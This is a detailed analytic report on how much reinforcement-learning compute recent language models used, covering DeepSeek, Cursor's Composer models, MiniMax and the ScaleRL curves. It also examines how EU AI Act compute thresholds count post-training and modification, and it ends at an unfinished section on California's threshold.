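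### DeepSeek's 10 percent

In the introduction to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025), DeepSeek puts the post-training budget above 10 percent of pretraining cost. In the results, it applies that figure to the reinforcement-learning budget alone. Both can be true, but the second claim is stronger because post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek doesn't give the GPU-hours behind either claim.

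The V3.2 paper also doesn't define "pre-training cost". V3.2 descends from V3, whose pretraining took 2.66 million GPU-hours, so a tenth would be about 266,000 GPU-hours, or $530,000. That is 1.8 times R1's total. If the 10 percent refers to FLOP, a tenth is 3.3 × 10^23, more than nine times R1's. Reinforcement learning at 5 to 20 percent utilization would then have taken between 460,000 and 1.9 million GPU-hours. "Cost" suggests money or chip time, which favours the lower estimate. The 10 percent is a minimum under either reading.

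It is also unclear how many models the budget covers. DeepSeek first used large-scale reinforcement learning to train specialist models for six areas, including mathematics, programming and web search. It used these models to generate training examples for the final model, which then went through thousands of reinforcement-learning steps. The 10 percent may or may not include the specialists' training. Nor is it clear whether the pretraining figure includes the additional 944 billion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3.2 to adapt it to a form of attention that takes less compute.

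For the V4 models of 2026, DeepSeek kept the specialists but replaced the final round of mixed reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. In this method, the final model writes its own answers, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of a specialist (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). More than ten specialists served as teachers. DeepSeek's description of this pipeline includes no budget comparable to V3.2's 10 percent. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion pretraining tokens, so its pretraining took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as V3's. Reinforcement-learning compute would have to triple to stay at the same share of pretraining compute.

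### Developers who start from someone else's model

The highest shares come from Cursor, which makes a code editor and trains its own coding models, called Composer. For Composer 1.5, Cursor scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further than it had for the model's predecessor, using the same base model. According to Digital Applied, a marketing firm's website, post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model.

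For a later version, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85 percent of the model's compute to "additional training and RL". Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If the other 15 percent is Moonshot's training, Cursor used 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot did. The 85 percent includes continued pretraining on a large amount of code, which Cursor did before reinforcement learning, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor has not said how it divided the compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

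Smaller open projects show that such shares are far from universal. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), on a model for Indian languages, lists the H200 GPU-hours for each stage of training:

| Stage | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Preparing the embeddings | 139 |
| Continued pretraining, three phases | about 35,100 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 17,200 |
| Reinforcement learning | 763 |
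| Compressing the finished model | 8 |

Reinforcement learning took 1.4 percent of the listed hours, and supervised fine-tuning took more than 20 times as many. The list omits discarded runs and side experiments. The released model was trained with reinforcement learning for only 40 steps.

Olmo 3, a fully open model, shows how much such omissions can matter. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports about nine days of post-training for the 32-billion-parameter version, including supervised fine-tuning, training on preferred answers and reinforcement learning. Its developers ran each stage several times to find good settings, because the theory of reinforcement learning is still too undeveloped to predict them. The paper also reports that testing intermediate versions took a larger share of the compute than in pretraining, because reasoning models write such long answers.

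### The published figures

| Model | Date | Figure | Unit or comparison | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 147,000 | H800-hours, all added training | Disclosed |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Spring 2025 | 140,000 | H100-hours | Disclosed |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Spring 2025 | 4 × 10^19 | FLOP | Estimated by Epoch AI |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 10 times | Compared with o1 | Disclosed |
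| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | $534,700 | Rental cost | Disclosed |
| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | 267,000 | H800-hours | Inferred from the cost |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About equal | Compared with pretraining, unit unknown | Disclosed, without numbers |
| Olmo 3 32B | December 2025 | 9 days | Cluster time, all post-training | Disclosed |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Over 10% | Of pretraining cost | Disclosed |
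| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | At least 266,000 | H800-hours | Inferred from V3's hours |
| Composer 1.5 | 2026 | Over 100% | Of the base model's pretraining, all post-training | Reported by Digital Applied |
| Composer 2.5 | 2026 | 85% | Of all compute, with further pretraining | Disclosed |
| Indian-language model | October 2026 | 763 | H200-hours | Disclosed |

### Converting hours to operations

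Four of these models have compute figures in GPU-hours and pretraining runs of roughly known size. The next table converts the hours to FLOP, using Epoch AI's utilization range of 5 to 20 percent and a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second.

| Model | Added training (FLOP) | Pretraining (FLOP) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.6 × 10^22 to 1.0 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.8 to 3% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 2.5 × 10^22 to 1.0 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^25 | 0.06 to 0.25% |
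| MiniMax-M1 | 4.8 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^23 | Over 2.1 × 10^24 | Under 2 to 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (minimum) | 4.7 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.4 to 6% |

The estimate from R1's token count, 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP, is near the bottom of R1's range. If the other models' training runs used their chips about as inefficiently, their true figures are also near the bottom of their ranges. All four ranges are within a factor of eight of one another, so the open models of 2025 show little of the rapid growth that OpenAI and xAI described.

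Much of the difference in share comes from pretraining compute. Nvidia and DeepSeek spent almost the same number of GPU-hours on their added training, but Nvidia started from a Llama model that had taken 12 times as much compute to pretrain as V3, so Nvidia's share is about a twelfth of DeepSeek's. Cursor's 85 percent probably also partly reflects its base model, since the same amount of reinforcement learning would be a larger share with a smaller base model.

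The same conversion affects Grok 4. If xAI spent equal GPU-hours on pretraining and reinforcement learning, and utilization was at the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, reinforcement learning used half as many FLOP as pretraining.

Even utilization varies between projects. MiniMax stopped any answer in which 3,000 tokens in a row each had a probability above 99 percent, a sign that the model was repeating itself. Such answers may have left many of R1-Zero's chips idle. M1 also uses a form of attention that requires less compute, so an answer of 100,000 tokens takes about a quarter of the compute that R1 would need. An hour on the same chip could therefore produce more training text.

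### Work before and around the main run

Finding problems of suitable difficulty takes compute. MiniMax had a strong reasoning model try each mathematics problem ten times and kept nearly 50,000 that were neither impossible nor too easy. Testing those problems took almost 500,000 answers, and testing the rejected ones took more. For one group of V3.2's tasks, DeepSeek kept only those that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. Testing the 4,417 tasks it kept took about 440,000 attempts, a twelfth of the number of rollouts in R1-Zero's entire training. Neither company says whether its published figure includes this work, although MiniMax's description of a single run suggests that its figure does not.

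Scoring answers by rules takes almost no compute, but developers now often use a language model to score them. For general requests, DeepSeek had a model judge V3.2's answers against criteria written for each prompt. In V4, the model in training also acts as the judge and reasons about the answers it scores. Generating these judgments also takes compute, which a FLOP count based only on the answers would miss.

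Compute spent on synthetic examples is harder to classify. DeepSeek trained V3.2's specialists with reinforcement learning, then used their answers for supervised fine-tuning of the final model. The specialists' training could reasonably count as reinforcement learning for V3.2, as preparation of its data, or as training of separate models. On-policy distillation in V4 makes the distinction even less clear, because the final model learns from its own rollouts, as in reinforcement learning, but the signal comes from a teacher's probabilities instead of a reward.

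### Rollouts with tools

R1's training problems needed only a written answer. Later models also train as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on about 85,000 such tasks, including about 50,000 web-search tasks and 25,000 software problems. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to train o3 to use tools, as did xAI with Grok 4.

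Agent tasks make token counts less reliable because the model also has to process text it did not write. Suppose it writes 20,000 tokens during a task and reads 80,000 tokens of web pages and program output. The software keeps stored information about earlier text, so each token goes through the model once during the rollout and again during training. With V3's 37 billion active parameters, the total is

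100,000 × 8 × 37 billion ≈ 3.0 × 10^16 FLOP.

Counting only the 20,000 tokens that the model wrote gives a fifth of that. Attention adds more compute, and the text in such tasks can be very long. When DeepSeek tested V3.2 on web searches, over 20 percent of cases exceeded the model's limit of 128,000 tokens, which is 16 times the average length assumed for R1-Zero's answers.

The same task can also take quite different amounts of compute depending on how the software handles earlier reasoning. R1 discarded its reasoning whenever a new message arrived. With tools, this approach forced the model to think through the whole problem again after every call. DeepSeek changed V3.2 to keep its reasoning until the user sends a new message, and V4 keeps it throughout a task with tools.

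GPU-hours can also track FLOP less closely. A web search takes time, and a software project's tests can run for minutes. If the GPUs have no other rollouts to work on in the meantime, they add to GPU-hours but not to FLOP. The tests mostly run on CPUs, which GPU-hours don't count.

### How long fast growth could last

In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that reinforcement-learning compute would catch up with the compute used in the largest training runs, more than 10^26 FLOP, perhaps within a year. The projection assumed tenfold growth every three to five months, based on the jump from o1 to o3. After that, reinforcement-learning compute would have to grow more slowly, at the same rate as training compute in general, about fourfold a year. Epoch AI used its earlier estimate of R1's reinforcement-learning compute as a possible starting point. DeepSeek's later figures imply a starting point about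 20 times lower, which would delay the projected date by four to seven months at the assumed growth rate.

The slowdown follows from the small starting share. With pretraining compute set to 1, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning changes the total as follows:

| Reinforcement learning | Total | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 450% |

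Raising reinforcement-learning compute from 0.01 to 0.1 times pretraining compute adds little to total training compute, while raising it from 1 to 10 times makes the total more than five times as large. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also attributes the large increases so far to a very low starting point and expects further large increases to become impractical soon.

If xAI's description is accurate, Grok 4 reached parity only two months after Epoch AI's projection. Five months later, DeepSeek was still between 1 and 10 percent in FLOP, unless its budget was well above the minimum it stated. Cursor could go past parity because Moonshot had already paid for the pretraining. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute, and will have to pay for both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

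Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 had each used less than 10^26 FLOP, which would also be an upper limit on the compute used for their reinforcement learning. That reinforcement learning could still have cost the hundreds of millions of dollars that Amodei predicted, because $300 million buys between 2.7 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP at $2 per GPU-hour and 5 to 20 percent of an H100's peak throughput.

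A shortage of suitable problems could also limit reinforcement learning, as Epoch AI warned, and developers have since put a lot of effort into making more of them. xAI extended its checkable training data well beyond mathematics and code, and DeepSeek had a model build more than 1,800 practice environments for V3.2, each with a program to check the answers. Methods have probably improved as well. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* suggests that reinforcement learning has become substantially more compute-efficient since o1 and o3. In one MiniMax experiment, the company's new algorithm matched DAPO with half as many training steps. A developer could therefore report the same reinforcement-learning compute as a year earlier and still have trained its model considerably further.

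## What additional reinforcement-learning compute buys

Developers can forecast the loss of a large pretraining run from smaller runs. Reinforcement learning had no established equivalent until Khatri, Madaan and colleagues published *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* in October 2025. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, compared with 147,000 on the older, slower H800 for R1's additional training.

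### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues mostly trained a dense model with 8 billion parameters. They used a public set of 53,000 mathematics problems and held back 1,000 of them for testing. Every 100 steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of correct answers:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited training. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

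For the longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, the fit gave A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909. If the starting pass rate was 0.30, which is an assumption made here for illustration, the curve predicts these values:

At 50,000 GPU-hours: 0.30 + 0.345 / (1 + 0.075) = 0.621

At 100,000 GPU-hours: 0.30 + 0.345 / (1 + 0.023) = 0.637

The second 50,000 GPU-hours therefore add 1.6 points, and another 100,000 would add about half a point.

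The researchers fitted this curve using only the first half of the run, and the second half followed it closely. They also used the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a run on Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, to forecast the run up to 45,000 GPU-hours. Both forecasts succeeded, but neither was a very hard test. According to the formula, each model had already made at least 90 percent of its possible gain when the forecast began, whatever the starting pass rate, so the researchers mainly had to predict where the curve would flatten.

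The S-curve's prediction of the eventual pass rate is still useful, because other curves get it wrong. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted an eventual pass rate of 100 percent from the same data. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's prediction to 74 percent, while the S-curve's stayed at 64.5 percent.

### Ceiling and speed

A training method that performs better in a short run can perform worse in a long one. The table compares two versions of ScaleRL, the training recipe developed from these experiments, with different batch sizes (the number of rollouts per update). The pass rates come from the published fits, again with a starting value of 30 percent.

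| GPU-hours | Batch of 768 | Batch of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 54% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 59% | 46% |
| 25,000 | 61% | 58% |
| 50,000 | 61% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |

The smaller batch is far ahead at first, but the larger one overtakes it at about 38,000 GPU-hours.

To find out which choices matter, Khatri and colleagues first changed one setting at a time in a simple method resembling GRPO. They then combined the best settings into ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The two sets of experiments gave different answers:

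| Choice | Effect on the simple method | Effect within ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|
| CISPO instead of DAPO's objective | Much higher ceiling | Similar ceiling, reached faster |
| More precise (32-bit) arithmetic in the last layer | Ceiling rises from 52 to 61% | Little effect on the 8-billion model, some on Scout |
| Leaving out questions with uniform results | Higher ceiling | Similar ceiling |
| Generating and training at the same time | Faster, slightly higher ceiling | Similar ceiling, reached faster |
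| How to rescale the advantages | Little effect | Similar ceiling |

CISPO, an objective from MiniMax, keeps a token in the update and caps its weight when its probability has changed too much, whereas GRPO's clipping removes it. The last-layer arithmetic matters because one program generates the answers and another trains on them, and small rounding differences between the two distort the probability ratios that the algorithm depends on.

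A rounding problem could lower the ceiling by 9 points, so the ceiling does not measure what the base model is capable of, and a model that has stopped improving may only need a better training method. Within ScaleRL, however, nearly all the ceilings were within 2 points of one another, about the variation between repeated runs. Once a method is sound, most refinements seem to reduce the compute needed without changing the final result.

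Larger changes in scale still raised the ceiling. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised the ceiling from 61 to 64.5 percent, but the model needed more than four times as much compute to get halfway to its ceiling. Scout's ceiling was 71 percent, and it passed the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. R1-Zero's accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the length limit, which fits this pattern. A curve fitted to the earlier steps would not have predicted the jump.

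The researchers also tested a recipe labelled as DeepSeek's, which became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours as more answers reached the length limit. This is weak evidence about R1 itself because the test used a clipping margin ε of 0.2, while DeepSeek reported a value of 10 for R1's first round of reinforcement learning. In the DAPO experiments, changing this margin changed the ceiling.

### The slopes in OpenAI's charts

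The best-known curves for a commercial model are the two AIME charts in OpenAI's 2024 announcement of o1, one for training compute and one for test-time compute. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so a straight line means that each equal gain requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that steady progress on such a chart hides exponentially rising costs.

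OpenAI removed the amounts of compute from the axes, but a reader can still measure ratios. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), did so for these charts and for the later one that includes o3:

| Type of compute | Increase | AIME accuracy | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, o1 | 100 times | 20 to 80% | 30 |
| Training, o1 | 100 times | 33 to 66% | 16.5 |
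| Training, o1 and o3 | 10,000 times | 26 to 88% | 15.5 |

By this reading, a tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute helps about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. Ord concludes that going from 20 to 80 percent takes 100 times the inference compute or 10,000 times the reinforcement-learning compute. The 10,000 figure is rounded. At 15.5 to 16.5 points per tenfold increase, gaining 60 points would take about 4,300 to 7,400 times the reinforcement-learning compute.

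Ord then compares reinforcement learning with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took roughly 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier estimates put the equivalent increase in inference compute at about 1,000 times, or three tenfold increases. Doubling that to six gives 1,000,000 times for reinforcement learning. This estimate is much less certain than the AIME comparison, because it assumes that one exchange rate holds across very different tasks and amounts of compute.

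Even at these rates, the first increases in reinforcement-learning compute were worthwhile. Ord estimates that o1 would have needed three times as many tokens per answer to match o3. If the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added about 9 percent to total training compute, OpenAI used that extra compute once and avoided tripling the tokens in every answer. This advantage ends once reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pretraining.

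In a February 2026 reply, Epoch AI agreed that using more inference compute is often the cheaper way to improve performance on a task the model can already do. It was more sceptical about the factor of 10,000, which rests on a few points from charts without units. It also noted that ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as GRPO's in the comparison by Khatri and colleagues, although those runs were much smaller than o1's or o3's. OpenAI had little reason to make its early reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the budget.

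ScaleRL's curve is another reason for caution, because its slope changes. With the values used above, going from 3,450 to 34,500 GPU-hours adds 26 points, and the next tenfold increase adds 4. Ord also assumes that OpenAI's points lie on the middle of an S-curve. A slope measured there would overstate later gains on the same test, and could understate gains on a harder test where the model is still near the bottom of the curve.

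Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do some tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference. The inference cost of a given result also falls over time. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score 27 percent in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score in December, at roughly a third of the cost.

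Ord wrote in October 2025 that reinforcement learning had few gains left that would take little compute. Models have improved a great deal since then, but this does not refute him, because some of the improvement may come from pretraining. OpenAI's pretraining loss has also fallen much faster since early 2026. Separating the effects of reinforcement learning and pretraining would take training curves that the companies have not published.

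### One bit per rollout

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord also offers an explanation for the poor returns. In pretraining, the model gets a correct token at every position, whereas with a right-or-wrong reward it gets only one piece of feedback after thousands of tokens.

Information theory measures this in bits. If a rollout succeeds with probability p, its result carries on average

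H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) bits.

The average is highest at p = 0.5, where it is 1 bit, and falls to zero for problems that the model always or never solves. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) uses this formula to argue for training on problems that the model solves about half the time.

| Chance of success | Average bits per rollout | Bits in a success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
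| 25% | 0.81 | 2 |
| 12.5% | 0.54 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10 |

A token of pretraining text could carry at most about 16 bits, the amount needed to pick one entry from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Most tokens are fairly predictable from the preceding text, so Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. A 10,000-token rollout that yields 1 bit provides 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than pretraining. For an agent task of a million tokens, it is 3 million times less.

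The same calculation applies to DeepSeek's models. V3's pretraining offered about 4.4 × 10^13 bits (14.8 trillion tokens at 3 bits each). R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts offered at most one bit each for correct answers, or 5.3 million bits in total, about two thirds of a megabyte. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* gives the same figure. With the earlier estimates of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP for reinforcement learning, pretraining offered about 50,000 times as much information per FLOP.

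If reinforcement learning provides so little information, a model should be able to store what it learns in very few parameters. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, tested this with LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the smallest possible version, which added about 3 million parameters to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, did as well as training all the weights. In supervised fine-tuning on large datasets, small versions ran out of capacity and did worse than training all the weights.

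The experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning teaches a model few bits, but it also shows that those bits can be very useful, since R1-Zero gained 62 points on AIME from less than a megabyte of right-or-wrong results. Ord acknowledges that counting bits doesn't measure their usefulness. Much of what pretraining teaches, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, is of little use, while whether an answer is correct is nearly always relevant. The bit counts are also upper limits, and a model may learn much less from either pretraining or reinforcement learning.

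Other researchers object to treating every bit alike. In *sft v rl* (2025), a collection of replies to the argument, ScaleRL co-author Rishabh Agarwal argues that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change a model more than confirming a common one. The table supports his point, since a success with a 0.1 percent chance carries 10 bits. But the model would need about 1,000 attempts to find it, so the average information per rollout stays very low. Pretraining helps by making good answers common enough to find.

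In the same collection, Susan Zhang points out that the one-bit limit applies only when the whole answer gets a single right-or-wrong score. Scoring partial success, individual steps or individual tokens provides more information, as in DeepSeek-V4's on-policy distillation. But a denser signal is useful only if it is accurate, which is partly why DeepSeek gave up scoring individual steps when developing R1.

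Ord suspects that the shortage of information mainly limits breadth, so that models become very good at the tasks they practise while improving less elsewhere. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse, which fits Ord's view that the gains are narrow. However, supervised fine-tuning, which provides far more information per token than reinforcement learning, generally made the models forget more, so more information evidently does not guarantee broader ability.

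### Curves for other base models

Several studies from 2026 test whether results from one base model apply to another. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, spent about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They measured compute in rollouts:

C = questions per step × rollouts per question × number of steps.

The optimal number of rollouts per question rose with the compute budget, up to a limit. In one series with 32 questions per step, 512 rollouts per question beat 2,048 even at the highest budgets. More rollouts made the model more reliable on easy problems and helped it find rare solutions to hard ones.

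The general trend held for all three base models, but the best number of rollouts depended on the model, the size of the dataset and the difficulty of the problems. A developer could therefore use the trend as a guide but would still have to run experiments to find the best number. Khatri and colleagues had found little difference between 8 and 32 rollouts per question, but that range is too narrow to reveal the trend.

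Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, went further and tried to predict the curve from the base model. They used chess because it let them control all of the training data. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used GRPO to train them on puzzles. Most runs ended well before the models stopped improving, so the researchers could not estimate a ceiling reliably. They fitted a straight line instead:

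R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt, and L is the pretraining loss. N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C is the FLOP used for reinforcement learning. C_ref is a fixed reference value of C. The function f gives the score at C_ref, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in C.

Models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after reinforcement learning, and this correlation strengthened with more reinforcement learning. At 10^20 FLOP, the models' ranking by loss almost perfectly matched their ranking by score. Models that had seen more pretraining data also improved faster. The researchers also pretrained 14 versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mainly mathematical text, and found the same pattern.

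These results agree with Ivanov's finding that loss remains informative among models with reasoning training. Here, the amount and method of reinforcement learning were known and fixed. The models were small, shared their training data and recipe, and received at most about 10^20 FLOP of reinforcement learning. R1's extra training used several hundred times as much compute.

In the chess experiments, the best share of total compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent as the 20-million-parameter model's compute budget grew. R1's share was about 1 percent. The chess results don't establish the best share for a large language model, but they are consistent with Ord's view that reinforcement learning is an efficient use of compute while its share is small.

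Results depend on the task as well as the base model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted an S-curve and a straight line to the first 200 steps of two Qwen runs, then continued the runs to step 350, at almost twice the compute. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable over those first steps. Later, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that included programming levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts for mathematics were reliable in both runs, but forecasts for programming and planning were much less reliable.

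Meta reported in April 2026 that its Muse Spark model's training scores rose linearly with the logarithm of reinforcement-learning steps. Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in training compute. Smooth curves therefore seem common in reinforcement learning, but the values fitted for one base model do not apply to another. In the ScaleRL experiments, changing only the base model raised the ceiling from 61 to 71 percent and the midpoint from 2,542 to 4,242 GPU-hours.

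### Using a curve from outside

Total reinforcement-learning compute alone is not enough to predict a score from any of these curves. In the batch-size example, the same base model solves either 37 or 54 percent of the test problems after 5,000 GPU-hours. Fitting the S-curve's four unknown parameters takes at least four scores from different points in the run, and in practice many more. Some of those scores have to come from late enough in the run to show the gains slowing, or the ceiling will be a guess.

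The outsider would also need to know which base model the developer started from, what problems it trained on, how long the answers could be, and whether any of this changed during the run. Compute has to be measured in the same unit throughout, since a change that keeps the chips busier raises the score per GPU-hour without raising the score per FLOP. The scores also have to come from the kind of task the outsider cares about. In some ScaleRL runs with small batches, accuracy on the held-out problems kept rising after results on other benchmarks stopped improving.

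DeepSeek published R1-Zero's AIME scores throughout training and most of its training settings, which is enough to draw a rough curve of score against compute. That curve would not apply directly to R1, which was trained on worked examples before its own reinforcement learning. OpenAI's charts for o1 show scores at many points but no absolute amounts of compute. Readers can use them to estimate roughly how much a tenfold increase in compute improved o1's scores, but not to place another company's model on the same curve.

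## What a declared compute figure tells an outside verifier

An outsider needs a lot of information from the developer to use a reinforcement-learning curve. A government or treaty body may get only a rival's declaration of total training compute and have no way to test the model. Outsiders could test R1 because DeepSeek published the weights. But R1's compute and scores are known well enough to show how accurately a verifier could have judged its abilities from the compute figure alone.

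### R1 as a single number

By the rule of 6, V3's pretraining took 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP, and R1's additional training raises the total to 3.32 × 10^24. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers report compute to two significant figures, with a permitted error of 30 percent. At that precision, both models come to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The permitted error is about 28 times the compute used for R1's additional training.

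The verifier could still use the declared total of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to estimate the resources behind R1. At 15 to 35 percent of an H100's 16-bit peak, that much compute takes 2.6 to 6.2 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5 million to $12 million at $2 per hour. The verifier could also compare R1's total with those of known models. It is about a twelfth of Llama 3.1 405B's, so R1 would have looked well behind the largest models of 2024. A forecast based on V3's scores would have put R1 at about 40 percent on AIME 2024, half its actual score.

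The total does not reveal the model's size either. Training V3, with 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about as much compute as training a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 2.75 trillion tokens. The dense model needs more than five times as much compute for each token it generates, which matters to a verifier estimating how heavily a rival could use its model. The total also would not show that R1 had learned to write long chains of reasoning, or that smaller models could gain much of its ability by training on its answers.

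### How the European Union counts post-training

The EU amended its AI Act in 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the threshold for presumed systemic risk is still 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists eleven changes, which mainly concern deadlines, new prohibitions and enforcement. The Commission can adjust the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

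The Commission generally wants developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including pretraining, fine-tuning and generating non-public synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Rollouts appear to fall under this rule, because the model generates them and then trains on them. Operations count equally at any precision, so DeepSeek would have to count V3's 8-bit operations in full.

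Developers may leave out the compute for:

- synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- tests that do not improve the model
- exploratory research and failed experiments
- training the parent model in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models

These exclusions make R1's figure ambiguous. R1 learned from R1-Zero, and from the model produced by R1's second stage, only through written examples. If both count as parent models in distillation, DeepSeek could leave out their reinforcement learning, and about 1 × 10^22 FLOP of the estimated 3.5 × 10^22 would remain. However, the Commission also treats everything a developer does after a large pretraining run as part of the same model's life cycle. On that view, V3, R1-Zero and R1 are one model, and all the training counts.

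The result is the same under either reading. V3 and R1 are at a third of the threshold, and DeepSeek could have repeated R1's additional training about 190 times before reaching it. Cumulative counting matters more when reinforcement learning is a large share of the total. For example, a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining and the same amount of reinforcement learning passes 10^25 only if both are counted.

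The European Commission can also designate a model that is below the compute threshold. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this power exists for models that may still pose systemic risks. The Act's criteria include benchmark results, parameter count, dataset size, the tools a model can use and its number of users.

In January 2025, it would have been arguable whether R1 had high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". R1 matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming but was well behind it on factual recall and on ARC-AGI-1. The rules for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before then into compliance. The Commission expects the standard for high-impact capabilities to rise as models improve, so R1 would be a much weaker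 candidate today.

Unlike the verifier in this example, the Commission does not have to rely on declarations. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million since 2 August 2026.

### Training another company's model

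Suppose another company downloads V3-Base and repeats R1's training. The Commission generally treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if its modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For V3 that is

3.3 × 10^24 / 3 ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

R1's additional training is about 3 percent of this limit. The Commission's rule for models without systemic risk applies here, and it makes the share even smaller because it counts only compute that contributes directly to changes in the weights. If the rule excludes generation and the reference model's pass, about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP remains, or less than 2 percent of the limit. The company could therefore turn V3-Base into a model like R1 without taking on a provider's duties for the new model.

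If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, the limit is much lower: a third of 10^23 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^22, for an original model without systemic risk. R1's additional training is just above this limit, but only if generation is included. So the status of the same reinforcement-learning run could depend on how much the original developer had published and how the company counted its rollouts.

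The Commission reasons that a modification using a third of the original compute should change a model significantly, and that a relative limit applies equally to large and small models. R1 shows that a modification can change a model significantly with far less compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls it forward-looking, but some already appear to meet it. If Moonshot's training accounts for the 15 percent of Composer 2.5's compute that did not come from Cursor, Cursor used about 17 times the limit.

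Distillation is even less likely to reach the limit. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model on R1's examples took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below even the lower limit. The compute used to train R1 does not count towards the limit.

### California's threshold

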